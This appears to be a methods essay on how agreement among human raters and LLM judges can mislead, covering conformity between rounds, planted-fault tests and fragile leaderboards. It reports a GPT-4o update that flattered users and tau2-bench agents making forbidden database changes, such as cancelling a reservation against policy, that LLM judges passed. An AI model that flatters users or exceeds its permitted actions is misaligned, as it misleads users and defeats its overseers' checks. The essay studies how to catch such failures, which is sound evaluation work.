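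A high η² is necessary for comparing systems that really differ, but not sufficient. The 16 systems' summaries differed so much in length that η² for log length is 34%, so a rater who graded only by length would pass the test as easily as the experts did. To check for this, Narayanan removed the effect of length. The judge's average η² fell only from 40% to 37%, and the experts' barely changed.

η² can also be low because the two assistants are equally safe, in which case even a perfect panel would find no difference between them. The test doesn't apply to the medicines team, which graded only one assistant.

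Few published data sets allow this kind of check. Of 13 that Narayanan audited, only SummEval had the data needed to compare two panels item by item. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 had as many as five annotators but include ratings from only the three who agreed most, which makes the grades look more reliable than they were.

### How procedure raises agreement

SummEval's experts began with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49. After a second round, it was 0.71. In that round, the experts rechecked cases where any two of their three grades differed by more than two points. If two of the grades were within a point of each other, the third expert had to recheck theirs; otherwise, all three did. The experts could see one another's first-round grades. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could have pulled grades toward the first-round average, and say they encouraged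 the experts to remain critical.

One explanation for the rise is that the experts corrected oversights. On a five-point scale, a gap of three or four points is more likely to come from a missed sentence than from a difference in taste. The experts also continued to disagree most about coherence and relevance, which are more subjective. If they had simply conformed to one another, those disagreements should have disappeared too.

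The other explanation is that the experts conformed. The rule singles out whoever disagrees with the other two, even if only that person noticed a false statement. It also never prompts the experts to revisit a mistake that all three made.

Conformity among raters can greatly raise agreement without changing any majority verdict. Suppose three raters grade 100 answers, half of them bad, and each rater is independently right 80% of the time. Their kappa is 0.36, and they split on about 48 answers. The lone dissenter is wrong on about 38 of those and right on about 10. If every dissenter switches to the majority's grade, kappa rises to 1, but the majority is still wrong on the same 10 or so answers out of 100.

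Both explanations are probably partly true of SummEval, and the two alphas can't show how much each contributes. A sensible practice is to use the revised grades but report the first-round alpha as the measure of agreement, because only the first-round grades were independent.

Other studies show similar rises. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three people graded summaries of product reviews, and their alpha rose from 0.50 to 0.80 between rounds. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.86. The second paper plausibly attributes the improvement on relevance to fuller guidelines, but it also treats the overall rise as validation of its evaluation framework. The rise shows that the raters became more consistent, but they may have learned either to recognize relevance or to follow a convention.

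Agreement that rests on a shared convention may drop when a new rater joins. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports an AC1 of 0.62 among three experienced annotators on whether texts contained stigma. In the next round, with one newcomer and two returning annotators, AC1 was 0.22. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of items, and the returning annotators found it in 30% and 25%. The newcomer may have misunderstood the task, or the others may have shared an understanding that was missing from the written instructions. In either case, the earlier 0.62 reflected those particular annotators more than the guidelines.

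Showing raters the same machine-made suggestions has a similar effect. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 people to mark and label events in surveillance-style videos, half of them with labels drafted by a model. With the drafts, people worked 23% faster and agreed with one another more, but their labels were no closer to the human consensus, which is a weak standard because it included the labels under test. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes the reverse change, from a study in which annotators had reconciled their labels to a blind one in which eight annotators couldn't see the LLM judge's output. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.135 in the blind study, and the researchers attribute the large change in their results to the annotation procedure.

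As a practical compromise, *OpinSummEval* (2023) let annotators discuss the guidelines between rounds but forbade them to discuss which score to give, "to avoid false agreement". However, it sent any batch with a kappa below 0.61 back for another round. Repeating only the low-agreement batches raises the final kappa partly through luck, because batches that reached high agreement by chance aren't repeated.

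### LLM judges as tie-breakers

Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, tried using LLM judges to decide between human panels that contradicted each other. They took three published human evaluations, each of which two other teams had repeated under closely matched conditions. In each case, one repeat supported the original and the other contradicted it. Huidrom and Belz gave the same grading tasks to groups of three or four LLM judges. All 12 groups agreed strongly with one another, with the original and with the repeat that supported it.

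For summaries of meetings, for example, the judges' average scores for each system correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with those from the original study and at 0.94 to 0.98 with those from the repeat that supported it, but at only −0.15 to 0.06 with those from the repeat that contradicted it. The result was unclear only for the grammar of basketball reports, where even the evaluations that otherwise agreed did so less strongly. Huidrom and Belz conclude that this kind of agreement is evidence for the repeat that the judges agree with.

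The evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest, because the three studies compared only three, seven and five systems. With three systems, two unrelated sets of scores would have a correlation of 0.84 or more nearly one time in five, and 0.84 was the lowest correlation between the judges' scores and the original ones in that study. In the meetings study, one of the seven systems was actually a set of summaries written by people, which both the original raters and the judges rated well above the rest. Without it, the published averages give correlations of only 0.21 to 0.57 between the judges and the original raters. The judges could recognize the human summaries, but that is little evidence that they could rank the machines. The nine groups of judges in that study each contained four models drawn from the same six, so any two groups shared at least two models, and some of the agreement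 between groups came from this overlap.

Even so, the contradictory repeats look wrong. In one, raters scored two automatic systems above the human-written meeting summaries. In another, the best coherence scores went to a basketball system that fills in templates, which came last in the original study, in the other repeat and with the judges. Huidrom and Belz suspect that coding errors mismatched the scores and the items in the first case and reversed the signs of the scores in the second. Such errors are common. In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz found flaws in every experiment they had selected to repeat, including some where researchers had loaded the wrong system's outputs.

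LLM judges are a cheap way to find where a bug might be. They are much less useful when two groups of people have different standards, because the judges will agree more with the group whose standard is closer to their own. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models judged whether later research had answered particular questions in astronomy. Two frontier models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, while the human raters' kappa was 0.17. Every pair of models agreed more than any pairing of a model with a person. The models may have been more careful, or they may have shared an interpretation of the labels that the people didn't.

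### Items with more than one defensible grade

Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen is safe, and the assistant gives the correct limit for healthy adults without mentioning kidney disease. A pharmacist could reasonably pass this answer because it is accurate, or fail it for leaving out a warning. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term rating indeterminacy for cases where a rater considers several grades correct. This happens when an item lacks context (here, the user's health) or when the instructions don't fully define the property.

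Most grading tasks make raters choose one grade even when more than one fits. Guerdan and colleagues compare these forced choices with response sets, in which raters mark every grade that could reasonably apply.

Suppose ten pharmacists must grade the ibuprofen answer as a pass or a fail, and six pass it while four fail it. Those six may think only a pass is defensible and the other four only a fail, or all ten may think both grades are defensible and six happened to choose a pass. The grades are the same in both cases. But if the company withholds any answer for which at least half of its raters consider a fail defensible, it should release this one in the first case, where four raters do, and withhold it in the second, where all ten do.

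Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, nobody can work out from forced choices which answers raters consider reasonable (their "response sets") unless the form has an option for every combination of answers. For a pass-or-fail task, this means adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both grades are reasonable.

Raters can agree unanimously even when the correct grade is indeterminate. If all ten pharmacists think both a pass and a fail are defensible but habitually give the assistant the benefit of the doubt, they will all pass the answer, and raw agreement will be 100%.

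Raters' habits for choosing between two defensible grades can distort the selection of an LLM judge, because a judge that would accept the same two grades may give the other one. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected for agreement with forced choices, where raters must pick one grade, performed as much as 31% worse than judges selected using response sets, where raters mark every grade they consider defensible. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity but came second to last when ranked by forced choices.

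These figures partly depend on an assumption about how often a person who chose one grade would also have accepted the other. Guerdan and colleagues collected response sets from the models but only forced choices from people, so they simulated the human response sets, varying that rate. The 31% is the damage forced choices could do under some of those settings, and the typical damage may be smaller. Collecting both kinds of grade for just 100 items worked almost as well in their tests as having response sets for every item, so the remedy takes little enough work to try regardless.

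### Surface qualities and the GPT-4o update

Raters may also agree because the same surface quality sways them all. Suppose 160 of the medicines assistant's 200 answers are polished and 40 are clumsy, and 10% of each group are dangerous. If every rater passes the polished answers and fails the clumsy ones, kappa is 1. But 16 of the 160 passed answers are dangerous, the same 10% rate as in the full set, so the grading has not made the accepted answers safer.

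A team can look for this by checking discriminant validity, a term from psychology meaning that a measure of one property doesn't simply track a different one. The medicines team could ask a second group to grade only the tone of the answers. If the safety grades followed tone more closely than the accuracy of the doses, the first panel would not have been judging safety. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends defining the concept clearly before collecting grades, because otherwise nobody can say which other measures the grades should match and which they shouldn't.

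Agreeableness misled raters in the case of the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable replies. In a trial before launch, OpenAI judged the new model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because users' approval had helped shape the model, their approval in the trial was poor evidence that the training had gone well.

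OpenAI's expert testers had a better chance of noticing the model's sycophancy because they talked to it at length and knew how the company wanted it to behave. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the testers never explicitly flagged it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Management trusted the favorable numbers over the testers' vague unease, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

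The testers' unease was evidence about something the other tests didn't measure. That doesn't mean unease should always outweigh favorable results, since we can't tell from one failure how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. But OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, looked for what those had in common, and tested for it before launch. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when user trials look good.

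Average approval would have been an incomplete guide even without the flattery. OpenAI pointed out in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the rollback, that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. A model that most users like can still be bad for those who come to it angry or in distress, and the average won't show it.

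### Keeping disagreement or removing it

Some researchers therefore want to preserve disagreement. Gutiérrez and colleagues point out that higher agreement may be good, because raters have stopped placing boundaries arbitrarily, or bad, because they have stopped expressing real differences in judgment. If one of the medicines team's pharmacists fails every answer that doesn't recommend seeing a doctor, the company has to decide whether to require that recommendation. If the other four raters passed those answers, a majority vote would settle this policy question without anyone noticing it.

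The argument for clearer rubrics is that much disagreement comes from vague instructions and is therefore uninformative. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, first-round agreement was highest on faithfulness and on coverage of the main topics, both of which raters could check against the original reviews. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* recommends using fewer labels, wording criteria as checkable conditions, and measuring agreement between people before scoring any judge against them. The medicines team could ask whether an answer gives a maximum daily dose and whether that dose matches the national formulary, instead of asking whether the answer is safe.

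Five raters would probably agree closely on those two questions, but an answer could pass both and still recommend a dangerous combination of drugs. A rubric can raise agreement by replacing the property in the claim with one that is easier to grade. If the team uses the narrower questions, it also has to narrow its claim from "97% of the answers are safe" to "97% of the answers give the correct maximum dose".

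*Data Annotation as Measurement* suggests giving raters the same items again later to find out which kind of disagreement a team has. The medicines team could do this with the ten answers that split its panel. If a pharmacist grades an answer differently the second time, the answer or the instructions are probably ambiguous, and rewriting the instructions may help. If the pharmacists all repeat their original grades, they are applying different standards, and somebody at the company has to decide which one the release should meet.

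## Checking agreement against cases with known answers

A known-answer item is one whose correct grade was established independently of the panel. If a team mixes enough of these items into a panel's work, it can count how often all the raters accept a bad output, which no agreement statistic measures. In one 2026 study, three LLM judges unanimously accepted 19% of statements that contained a false number. In another, a judge that repeated its own verdict 98% of the time approved nearly every forbidden action in the sample.

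### Where the answers come from

The simplest way to get cases with known answers is to plant faults. The medicines team could have a pharmacist check 100 of the assistant's answers line by line, copy each one, and multiply a dose by ten in the copy. The team would then know that the copies are bad, whatever its five raters think of them.

For some tasks, a program can check the outcome. When an AI agent changes an airline booking, for example, a program can compare the resulting database with the correct one. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) used simulations to confirm which of 228 chip-design modules worked and which had bugs, then asked 12 LLMs to tell them apart by reading the code. Where no program can check the answer, researchers may be able to compare it with a trusted reference, such as a national formulary or the abstract of a published study.

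Answer keys also contain mistakes. Six of Mahmud's original 120 "buggy" modules worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the LLMs had apparently missed. It is therefore worth checking the misses by hand before blaming the raters.

The labels must come from outside the panel. If the medicines team used its five raters' votes as the answer key, any faulty answer that all five approved would be labelled good, and the panel's measured rate of false consensus would be zero. A key written by a model closely related to the judges has a milder form of the same problem. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used separate model families to write, check and judge their test items, and had three people decide the correct grades. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) relied more on a model, using GPT-5.6 Luna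 to check that each planted medical error was of the intended type, could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. The study also used programmatic checks and a review by clinicians.

### Why the set needs many bad items

A random sample of a good system's outputs contains few bad ones, so a rater can miss most of them and still score well. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs grade feedback on students' Python programs. Most of the judges recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would have been right about 91% of the time (0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25), slightly less often than a judge that approved everything.

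The set also needs good items, because a rater that rejects everything catches every fault. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 missed fewer than 2% of the bugs but rejected 59% of the correct modules. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise uses separate samples of correct and incorrect answers to estimate a judge's two error rates. Asking raters to name the fault also helps show whether they found it. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of Mahmud's buggy modules but correctly explained the bug in only 41% of them.

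### Designing planted faults

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, uses a method that other teams could copy. Ghafouri tested six LLM judges on the work of AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital records system.

1. Start with a run that passes both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter checker.
2. Copy the run and plant one fault, such as a tenfold dose or a missing laboratory check.
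3. Update any part of the final answer that the fault affects, so that the copy stays consistent.
4. Make harmless edits to other copies, such as reordering the fields in an order, to check that judges don't react to editing as such.
5. Have the judges grade originals and copies separately.

Ghafouri then subtracts the share of originals that the judges flag from the share of faulty copies they flag. The subtraction matters because judges who saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct originals. They flagged about the same share of the faulty copies whose final answer had not changed, so the difference was close to zero. When judges saw the full record, including the agent's reasoning, the difference was 0.75.

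Results also varied by type of fault. With the full record, a majority of the judges caught all of the tenfold dose errors, wrong patients and wrong codes, but only 35% of the cases in which the agent misreported a value from the patient's record. The benchmark's own grader, by contrast, caught every misreported value but passed all 38 runs with a missing laboratory check, because it didn't examine that step. The overall detection rate for the 416 faults therefore depends on how many of each type the researcher planted.

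Chen and colleagues studied how smaller edits affect judgments of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Edits such as turning "some" into "all" or deleting "may" should change the verdict, while edits such as a change of formatting should not. A good judge has to respond to the first kind and ignore the second, and neither ability implies the other. For example, a judge that always gives the same verdict ignores every harmless edit but also misses every fault.

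Thresholds were set so that each of seven judges kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits. The judges kept their verdicts on an average of 94.5% of these edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. They detected 45% of strengthened quantifiers and 21% of deleted hedges.

To decide which edits mattered, the three annotators compared each pair of sentences without knowing which one had been edited. They confirmed 246 of the 288 intended faults, so roughly one in seven would have been a bad test item. Some padding that was meant to be harmless also failed the check, because phrases such as "as is well known" add a claim that isn't in the evidence. Chen and colleagues dropped any type of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time.

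Superficial cues can also reveal planted faults. *RXSynth* (2026) pairs faulty Java code with its repaired version, and a rule based only on whether the repair adds code distinguishes the two 84.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues found a weaker cue in RewardBench, where choosing the shorter answer is right for 59.7% of pairs. Before trusting a high detection rate, the medicines team should check whether a rule based on length or formatting could match it.

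### JuryProbe

Zhou and Lin (2026) used known-answer items in *JuryProbe* to test when a panel's agreement deserves trust. They took true statements from FEVER, a public collection of factual claims with supporting evidence, and altered a number in 300 of them and a name in another 300. They kept 300 true statements for comparison with each set. One altered statement, for example, gave the release date of the film *Pacific Rim* as July 14, 2013 instead of July 12. Three small LLM judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) marked each statement true or false without references.

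Zhou and Lin calculate the judges' error correlation on the false statements, and a second figure that they call false-consensus lift:

lift = share of false statements that every judge accepts / (m₁ × m₂ × m₃)

Here m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the three judges' separate miss rates, so the denominator is the share that all three would accept if they made mistakes independently. For three raters with the shared blind spot described earlier, the lift is 0.2016 / 0.027, or about 7.5.

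The main results cover only the false statements that a stronger model, GPT-4o, could identify as false. This was meant to exclude statements that were too hard.

| | Altered numbers | Altered names |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 214 | 286 |
| Accepted by all three judges | 34 (15.9%) | 9 (3.1%) |
| Expected with independent errors | About 11 | About 0.5 |
| Lift | 3.13 | 18.13 |

The filter makes the panel look safer on numbers. The judges unanimously accepted 58 of all 300 statements with altered numbers (19%), although the lift was only 2.69.

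A high lift means that the judges are far from independent, but their agreement can still be good evidence. In later tests on the altered names, all three judges accepted 39.4% of true statements and 3.5% of false ones, so unanimous acceptance multiplied the odds that a statement was true by about 11. On the altered numbers, all three accepted 27.3% of true statements and 20.1% of false ones, so unanimous acceptance multiplied the odds by only 1.4. Agreement was almost worthless there, even though the lift was much lower than for the names. In a further set with altered attributes, a single unanimously accepted statement produced a lift of 55. Anyone reporting lift should also report the share of bad items that every rater accepted.

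#### The thresholds and the held-out tests

Zhou and Lin treat a panel as high-risk if the mean error correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5, and the excess of false consensus is statistically significant (p < 0.05). To test significance, they shuffle each judge's misses among the false statements 3,000 times and count how often the shuffled votes contain as much false consensus as the real ones. They chose the thresholds after seeing early results on altered numbers and then froze them, so the results on altered numbers are a weaker test of the thresholds than the results on other sets.

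For each set, Zhou and Lin split the statements randomly into two halves, each with 150 true and 150 false statements. They used one half to decide whether the panel was high-risk and the other to measure the consequences. If the panel was high-risk, the same three judges rechecked every statement that a majority had accepted, using a trusted reference. Rejected statements stayed rejected. Zhou and Lin repeated this with ten random splits, and the panel was high-risk in all ten for both numbers and names. The splits reuse the same statements, so this is weaker evidence than ten fresh samples.

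| What the judges checked against references | False numbers accepted | True statements accepted (numbers set) | False names accepted | True statements accepted (names set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain majority vote) | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| Statements that split the panel | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% |
| Statements that a majority accepted | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Every statement | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

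The second row shows why reviewing only disagreements isn't enough. Many systems send an output to a person, or to a more expensive check, when the raters split. But if the raters all agree on a wrong answer, it gets no further review. Checking the split votes removed about half of the errors on numbers, and the 20.1% that remained were the false statements that all three judges had accepted.

The zeros in the third row come from the references. In a high-risk panel, JuryProbe does the same thing as a policy of rechecking every accepted statement, and its only contribution is to decide whether to look up the references at all. The policy also doesn't correct the panel's mistakes on true statements that it wrongly rejected, about four in ten here. Checking everything would have corrected them, but with two to three times as many judge calls.

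To check that the rule doesn't call every panel high-risk, Zhou and Lin also built a negative control from false statements that contradict themselves, which a judge can reject without outside knowledge. The rule did not call the panel high-risk in any of the ten splits. A plain majority accepted 1.3% of the false statements. Rechecking the accepted statements would have cut this to 0.9% but required looking up about 85 references per split. Checking every statement against a reference raised the share accepted to 13.8%, probably because the judges compared each statement with the reference and overlooked the contradiction within the statement.

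The rule was less discriminating on CREAK, a set of commonsense claims, where it rated the panel high-risk in 8 of 10 splits even though the majority accepted only 2.9% of the false claims. The rule didn't consistently clear the panel on any set of naturally written claims, so the study doesn't show that it can recognize a safe panel outside the artificial control.

#### How far the references help

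An altered statement is easy to catch when its source is beside it, so Zhou and Lin ran a harder test on 190 scientific claims that published research contradicts. Without references, all three judges accepted 10 of the claims. With the relevant abstracts, there were none that all three accepted, although the judges' remaining errors were still correlated.

Someone had already matched those abstracts to the claims, which a working system would have to do itself. When a basic keyword search picked the evidence instead, it found a relevant sentence for fewer than half of the false claims. Rechecking with this evidence still reduced the share of false claims accepted from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 60% to about 30%. The judges seem to have rejected many true claims because the search had not found the evidence that supported them.

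Larger judges didn't solve the problem. A panel of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false claims without references, twice as many as the small panel, partly because it accepted more claims of every kind. All of these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and every item was a short statement that was either true or false, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a frontier panel would grade long answers. JuryProbe also can't guarantee that a panel's error rate is below a chosen level, such as 1%, and a panel that stays under the thresholds may still be unsafe.

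A panel that passes a negative control can also fail later, when the kind of false statement changes. Zhou and Lin retested the panel that had passed the negative control, replacing the self-contradicting statements with ones containing altered numbers. The panel accepted 43% of the false statements, which would have gone unnoticed without the new test.

### Forbidden actions on tau2-bench

Judges of AI agents have the same weakness. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents through 2,160 conversations on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or retail customers and can change the company's database. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the final database and the agent's actions with a known correct outcome. Companies rarely have a known correct outcome for conversations with real customers, so Im also used a common substitute,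 an LLM judge (GPT-4.1 mini) that read the transcript and passed or failed the agent.

When the judge graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. Almost all the mismatches were in the same direction, with the judge passing 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed.

The benchmark can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations by hand without seeing either score. Their labels for whether the agent had handled the request correctly matched the benchmark an estimated 82% of the time and the judge 58%. One of the two annotators was the study's author, which isn't ideal, but the gap is large.

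In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a forbidden write, meaning it changed the database when it should have made no changes. In one of them, it canceled a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel, though the conversation was polite and smooth. The judge passed all 11. It still passed 10 when Im gave it full transcripts instead of shortened ones, and it passed all 11 again when Im added the policy document.

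A simple rule caught all 11. It fails any conversation in which the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or made no change when the task called for one. The comparison favors the rule, because the answer key tells it whether a change was called for, while the judge had to work that out. Im also counted a case as a forbidden write only if the agent had made an unexpected change, so the rule couldn't have missed one.

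A fairer test is the 53 conversations in which the annotators thought the agent had been wrong to change the data, wrong to leave it alone, or wrong in what it changed. The rule caught 24 of these, the judge 8 and the benchmark 40. In most of the cases the rule missed, the agent needed to make a change but made the wrong one. Still, a company can often say in advance which kinds of request should lead to a change, and the rule then costs almost nothing to run.

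A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes. When given the policy document, it passed none of them, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct in every respect. With the document, it would have had a perfect score on a test made up only of forbidden writes.

### How many items a test needs

Eleven cases are enough to reject the weaker judge, because it would pass all 11 less than 5% of the time if its true miss rate were below 76%. But they are too few to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's miss rate precisely. Its 6 misses are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 83%.

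When a panel catches every planted fault, the number of faults limits what the team can conclude. If the panel's true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses none of n faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Planted faults, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
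| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the panel misses one fault out of 300, the bound rises to 1.6%, and with two misses it is 2.1%. The team should count misses by the same rule it uses to accept outputs. If it accepts only unanimous passes, a miss is a faulty output that every rater passed, and if it goes by majority, a miss is one that most raters passed.

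If a team wants unanimous passes to cut the share of bad outputs from 10% to 1%, as in the earlier example, it needs evidence that the panel unanimously passes no more than about 9% of bad outputs. That takes at least 32 planted faults with no misses. Cutting the share to 0.1% takes about 330, also with no misses. Both figures assume that the panel passes nearly all good outputs.

The formula treats each fault as a separate test. Three hundred faults planted in copies of the same 30 answers provide less information than 300 faults in different answers, because a rater who understands one answer well may catch all ten of its faults. The bound is also weaker for any single type of fault. If the 300 faults include 30 of each of ten types, the team can say only that the panel misses less than about 10% of any given type.

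Small tests are also poor at detecting shared mistakes. When Zhou and Lin retested their panel after switching entirely to altered names, a test with 95 false statements flagged a problem in all ten splits. A test with 50 did so in six, and one with 25 in only three.

### Why the bound covers only faults like those planted

If the medicines team plants 300 tenfold doses and its panel catches them all, the panel probably misses fewer than 1% of tenfold doses. But if a fifth of the assistant's real mistakes repeat the outdated dose limit that all five raters learned, the panel still passes at least 20% of the bad answers. Applying the 1% figure to all mistakes assumes that the planted faults are a random sample of the faults the panel will face. Planting more tenfold doses can't correct for leaving out other kinds of fault.

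Mahmud measured this gap. For 42 of the chip designs, Mahmud had both a real bug, from an LLM's incorrect code, and an artificial one, made by changing a single operator in the correct code. Across 12 models, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that the artificial bugs were easier to catch because each was a single symbol that looked out of place, while the real ones were in model-written code that looked right.

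Planted faults may still show which rater is better. *DataTrace* (2026) compared faults planted in data systems with ten real incidents. The two sets contained entirely different kinds of faults, but three models ranked in the same order on both. This is only weak evidence, because there were so few models and incidents.

A team can make its faults more realistic by collecting them from user complaints and earlier versions of the system. It can also check some accepted outputs against an outside source. If the medicines team looked up every dose in the 188 answers its panel passed unanimously and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.6% of such answers contain a wrong dose, provided that later questions resemble these. That bound would cover both outdated limits and tenfold doses, even if nobody had thought of either in advance. It would not cover dangerous drug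 combinations unless the team looked those up too.

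## Testing the verdict by changing the raters

A verdict that changes when one rater leaves the panel is weak evidence, even if agreement was high. A team can check for this by changing who votes and recomputing the verdict, without knowing any correct grades. The share of verdicts that change is the flip rate. The tests below run from the weakest, which needs only the existing votes, to the strongest, which needs entirely new raters.

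| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Count the votes | How many votes would have to change to reverse the verdict? |
| Leave one rater out | Does the verdict depend on any single rater? |
| Exclude raters with a stake | Does it depend on raters who benefit from the result? |
| Swap a rater | Would it change if somebody else had taken one rater's place? |
| Resample the raters | How much might it vary between similar panels? |
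| Use a fresh panel | Would entirely different raters reach it too? |

A team can apply these tests to single outputs or to the overall result, such as a pass rate or a ranking. Many verdicts on single outputs can change without changing the overall result, but sometimes a few changes are enough to reverse it.

### Counting the votes

Suppose five raters grade 200 outputs and every output passes by majority vote, 120 of them by 5–0, 50 by 4–1 and 30 by 3–2. Reversing a 3–2 verdict takes one changed vote, reversing a 4–1 verdict takes two, and reversing a 5–0 verdict takes three.

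Suppose each vote has a 5% chance of reversing, independently of the others. A three-to-two pass becomes a fail if more passes than fails reverse. Usually this means one pass reverses and the other four votes stay the same, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 12.2%. Rarer combinations raise the total to 12.9%. The chance of the verdict flipping is 1.3% for a four-to-one pass and 0.1% for a unanimous one.

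Votes can also reverse together, for example because all five raters read the same new safety guidance. If all five votes always reverse together, every output's verdict has a 5% chance of flipping, however large the margin.

| Original vote | Outputs | Expected flips, independent reversals | Expected flips, all five reverse together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 120 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| 4–1 | 50 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
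| 3–2 | 30 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Total | 200 | 4.7 | 10.0 |

Each vote is equally likely to reverse in both cases, but the number of verdicts that flip more than doubles, and most of the flips are then in unanimous verdicts rather than close ones. If half of each vote's 5% risk of reversal comes from events that reverse all five votes, about 7.3 verdicts flip, 3.0 of them unanimous.

The effect on the overall result can be much larger. Say the company will release the system only if at least 190 of the 200 outputs pass. The chance of losing 11 or more passes is below 1% if the votes reverse independently, but about 42% if all five reverse together.

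### Rankings that depend on a few votes

The release decision in this example could also change if just 11 of the 1,000 votes reversed, one on each of 11 close outputs. Rankings of AI models can be far more fragile than that. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model *i* a score θi so that

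P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − θj))

and chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. If an AI model had a probability p of winning a comparison, a loss pulls its score down roughly in proportion to p, while a win raises it in proportion to 1 − p. A strong model's loss to a very weak one therefore affects its score much more than a routine win does.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking to confirm that it changed. Removing two of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In those votes, one of the two had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

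Changing the leader on MT-Bench required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and carefully written questions make it more stable. But the MT-Bench data cover only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would also make the leader harder to change. Using LLM judges made no consistent difference. With LLM judges, changing the leader required removing 9 of 49,938 votes on Chatbot Arena and 40 of 2,400 on MT-Bench.

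ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026, and later work supports its main finding. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) tested seven data sets, including basketball and tennis results. Its search changed the leader on Chatbot Arena by removing five votes or reversing three. Meeting a stricter standard, in which one model had to overtake another by more than the statistical uncertainty in their scores, took about 13 times as many changes on average. Thirty changes chosen at random barely moved the rankings.

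The result therefore describes a worst case. The top two models were almost tied, so a reader shouldn't choose between them by rank, but the result doesn't show that the rest of the ranking is unreliable. More votes won't necessarily help, since ICML's abstract for a 2026 keynote on the work reports that this sensitivity does not disappear as data accumulate.

### Leaving one rater out

In the five-rater example, removing one rater turns a three-to-two vote into a tie if that rater voted with the majority, but it can't reverse any verdict. Each of the 30 three-to-two verdicts has three majority raters, so the five possible removals create 90 ties, an average of 18 per removal. That average follows from the vote counts alone, but the leave-one-out test also shows which rater the close verdicts depend on most.

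A published test fits this arithmetic exactly. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five LLM judges sort 6,675 mostly malicious prompts by whether they asked for working software or for information. Removing each judge in turn changed between 181 and 223 labels, 970 in total. The judges had split three to two on 318 prompts, which account for 954 of the changes (3 × 318). The other 16 came from four prompts on which one judge had refused to vote and the rest had split two to two, so removing any of the four voters broke the tie.

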